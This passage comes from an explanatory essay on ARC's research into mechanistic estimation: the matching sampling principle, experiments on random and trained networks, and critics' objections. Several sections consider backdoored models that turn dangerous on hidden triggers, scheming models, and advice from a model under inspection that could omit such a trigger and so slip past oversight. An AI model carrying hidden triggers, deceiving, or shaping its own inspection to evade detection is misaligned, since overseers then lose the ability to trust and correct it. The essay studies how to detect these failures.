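Nobody has proved the conjecture. ARC thinks that even if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that a weak version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, study random neural networks as an alternative to random reversible circuits.

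### Matching random sampling

V only accepts or rejects, but we need a number to judge how often a network will fail. We usually get one by running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error of this average is the variance of a single output divided by N. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimator with the right advice can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The advice can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters. The estimator must also be "mechanistic," meaning it works from the network's structure and does not generalize from observed outputs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose the advice suggests that a network with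 n-bit inputs outputs 0 on average, and the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ because it has no structural reason to think that the other inputs behave like those 100.

As described so far, the principle is trivial, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, the context, which the advice cannot depend on. The estimator has to give the average output for a random c, and its score is its squared error averaged over c.

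Two people could still write different advice for the same network and get different estimates, but we can now measure which is better. Take the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)." If we presume that the two brackets are independent, we estimate that it outputs 1 on 1/16 of inputs. If we advise the algorithm that x₂ appears in both brackets, the estimate rises to 1/8, which is correct. A thousand random inputs would be enough to reject 1/16, which is about six standard errors from the true value. We could not test the arguments about Nixon this way, because nobody had surveyed Quaker Republicans.

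### Random networks

In the main published test, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied cumulant propagation to networks with random weights. The networks had 2 to 12 hidden layers, with 4 to 256 neurons per layer, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. To get the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. They divided each squared error by the variance of a single output, so that sampling with N inputs scores exactly 1/N, and they measured computation in arithmetic operations.

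At a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most 10. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their method needs less time than sampling by a factor equal to the width if the target error is small enough. The advantage is only in the number of operations, and the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

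The method tracks every cumulant up to some order K, so there are no competing lists of correlations to merge. Above that order it assumes, with a few exceptions, that large groups of neurons have no joint relationship beyond what the smaller groups within them imply.

Wu and colleagues tested two defaults. One applies the presumption to every high-order term, and the other makes an exception for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. With their adjustments for repeated neurons, the error shrank in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grew, and without them it stopped shrinking. Their mathematical analysis had predicted this, so theory and measurement both support making the exception. In narrow networks, however, using more information by raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

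### Rare events and inputs nobody can sample

Measurement is least useful for rare failures, which are the ones ARC most wants to estimate. In an example from ARC, a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the advice shows that the conditions are independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸. But if other advice suggests that the first two have a common cause and always occur together, the estimate is 10⁻¹². We would need to run the network on around a trillion samples to find out which estimate is right.

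The matching sampling principle does not settle the choice between them either, because sampling estimates very small probabilities poorly. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹² and we take a million samples. The expected squared error of sampling is then 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that always returned 0 would have a squared error of 10⁻²⁴ and pass easily. An estimate just under 10⁻⁹ would also pass, though it is nearly a thousand times too high. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, but the principle does not guarantee this.

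Some evidence supports this hope. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their random networks to a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the average output became a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. It remained better than the alternatives they tried down to about two in a hundred million. Sampling can still check the answer at that level, since seventeen billion samples would contain about 300 cases of the event. We couldn't check a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ this way, and would have to trust that the method remains accurate.

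An earlier experiment on trained language models went less well. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate how often a small model produces a rare word, and finds that importance sampling does better than activation extrapolation, the approach inspired by heuristic arguments. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the word more likely, then corrects for having favored them. Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate the probability.

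Some inputs are impossible to sample. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC mentions a model that turns dangerous when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody knows how to factor. If one explanation of such a model includes the trigger and another leaves it out, both can match the results of every test we can run.

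### Trained networks

When a network's weights are random, it is reasonable to presume that high-order cumulants are small. Training can make particular high-order relationships important, and ARC expects that the algorithm will need advice identifying them. ARC has not yet shown that this works, even for very small networks.

ARC's *AlgZoo* describes networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 10 parameters handles lists of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers derived that error rate from the weights with a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers, they roughly matched sampling. A network with 432 parameters finds the right position in lists of ten 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its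 16 hidden neurons do (one approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one) but could not turn this into an estimate of its accuracy that was competitive with sampling. ARC says that producing such estimates for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

An estimate for a single network can be close by luck, so ARC proposes to add random noise to the weights and average the squared error over the noisy copies. Retraining the network from different random starting points would be better but takes more compute. Both methods require choosing a distribution of networks, and an estimator that does best on noisy copies might not do best on retrained ones. Christiano and colleagues considered the need for such a choice a serious weakness of accuracy, the formal standard they examined and rejected in 2024. ARC accepts that the matching sampling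 principle depends on the chosen distribution. This is more defensible here, because training with random seeds provides a natural distribution.

ARC has since announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks. It starts with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, where the published method begins to fail. Contestants can use sampling if it works best.

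### Two critics

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial concluded that the whole project rested on a confusion. On this view, one theory need not cover both logic and statistics just because primes, like many things in statistics, often behave like independent random events. Cats' coats are also random in predictable ways, and nobody expects a theory of statistics to explain cats as well. The mathematician saw the twin prime estimate as just a case where a simple model happens to work.

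A stronger form of the objection applies directly to conflicting arguments. If we model part of a circuit as random, the circuit determines whether two sets of its bits are independent, and this is an ordinary mathematical question. No presumption of independence is privileged over the others. If that is right, a general estimator has no principled way to choose between two presumptions, and each case needs its own proof.

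The mathematician later withdrew part of this, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. A complete account of why some circuits always output 0 would have to cover different kinds of reasons. One circuit might always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis, and the hypothesis is true. Another circuit's output might depend on only three of the input bits, and a random rule for combining three bits has a 1 in 256 chance of always giving 0. The first reason is a theorem and the second is statistical, but both explain why a circuit always outputs 0, so the account has to include both.

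This is a good reply to the complaint about cats, because it identifies a problem that neither logic nor statistics covers alone. It is a much weaker answer to the sharper objection, which the mathematician did not withdraw. Two other doubts also remained: some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can give a circuit a reason for its behavior that nobody can find without a secret key.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of its plans, though ARC recommends his posts. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) argues that some facts about a network have no explanation beyond the training data. For example, a language model puts "Obama" after "Barack" because people do. But if an explanation can take such regularities for granted, it could also take for granted that the model behaves well when asked to, and so fail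 to reveal deception. An explanation of limited size must also leave out most details, and Matolcsi saw no method for deciding which ones. The details that reveal a scheming model may have little effect on its performance, so an explanation of good performance could easily omit them.

In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, one ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application can avoid the problem of unexplained regularities. Another, writing in 2026 after returning to ARC, said that the plan had changed and that ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, taking only facts about the outside world as given. For instance, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances should follow from the rules and the two players' programs. A trillion-parameter network would have one explanation of about a trillion parameters, built up during training, and the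 estimator would work out unimportant details as needed. ARC would also prefer simple regularities to complicated ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to store, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

The new plan draws a clearer line than the old one, but it is also much more ambitious, as the researcher acknowledged. The 432-parameter network shows how far the plan is from being achieved. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

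### Advice that nobody checks

ARC has mostly avoided the problem of conflicting arguments by narrowing the task. V is never given opposing arguments, and the matching sampling principle requires only that one good advice string exists for each network. The 2022 stability condition was much stricter, because an estimate had to hold up against any further argument an adversary might add. Neither of the newer formulations limits what the estimator may conclude from bad advice.

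ARC argues that the estimator does not need to verify its advice. In one version of the principle, a second algorithm observes the network's training and writes the advice as training proceeds. Suppose the training process tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The second algorithm can detect this but has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to accept the advice without checking it. ARC considered requiring checkable advice, but expects that this would multiply the estimator's running time by the network's size. For a network with a billion parameters, an estimate that would have taken as long as a thousand runs of the network would take as long as a trillion.

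Trusting the observer is reasonable if it is a fixed algorithm with no stake in the answer, but much less so if the advice comes from the model under inspection or from a developer who wants to release it. Advice that omits a hidden trigger could do as well on random questions as advice that includes it, because hardly any random questions involve the trigger.

The same gap affects one of the original uses of heuristic arguments, which was to detect when a model does well for an unusual reason. In the method ARC described in 2024, we find arguments that explain why a model performs well on its training data, then flag any new input where the model does well but the arguments predict that it won't. For the camera that shows a smiling person, one explanation might be that a person is in the room, and another that the image shows whatever the viewer expects to see. Only the first would lead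 us to flag a faked image, but both could fit the training data equally well, so we can't use measured error on that data to choose between them.

Questions about safety, such as whether a model would ever undermine human control, are also rarely chosen at random, but the principle covers only an average over random contexts. In the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, the ARC researcher accepts that a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself. Two people could then supply different extra advice and get different answers. For a rare failure, no practical number of samples would show which advice to believe, and ARC has not proposed a rule for merging them.
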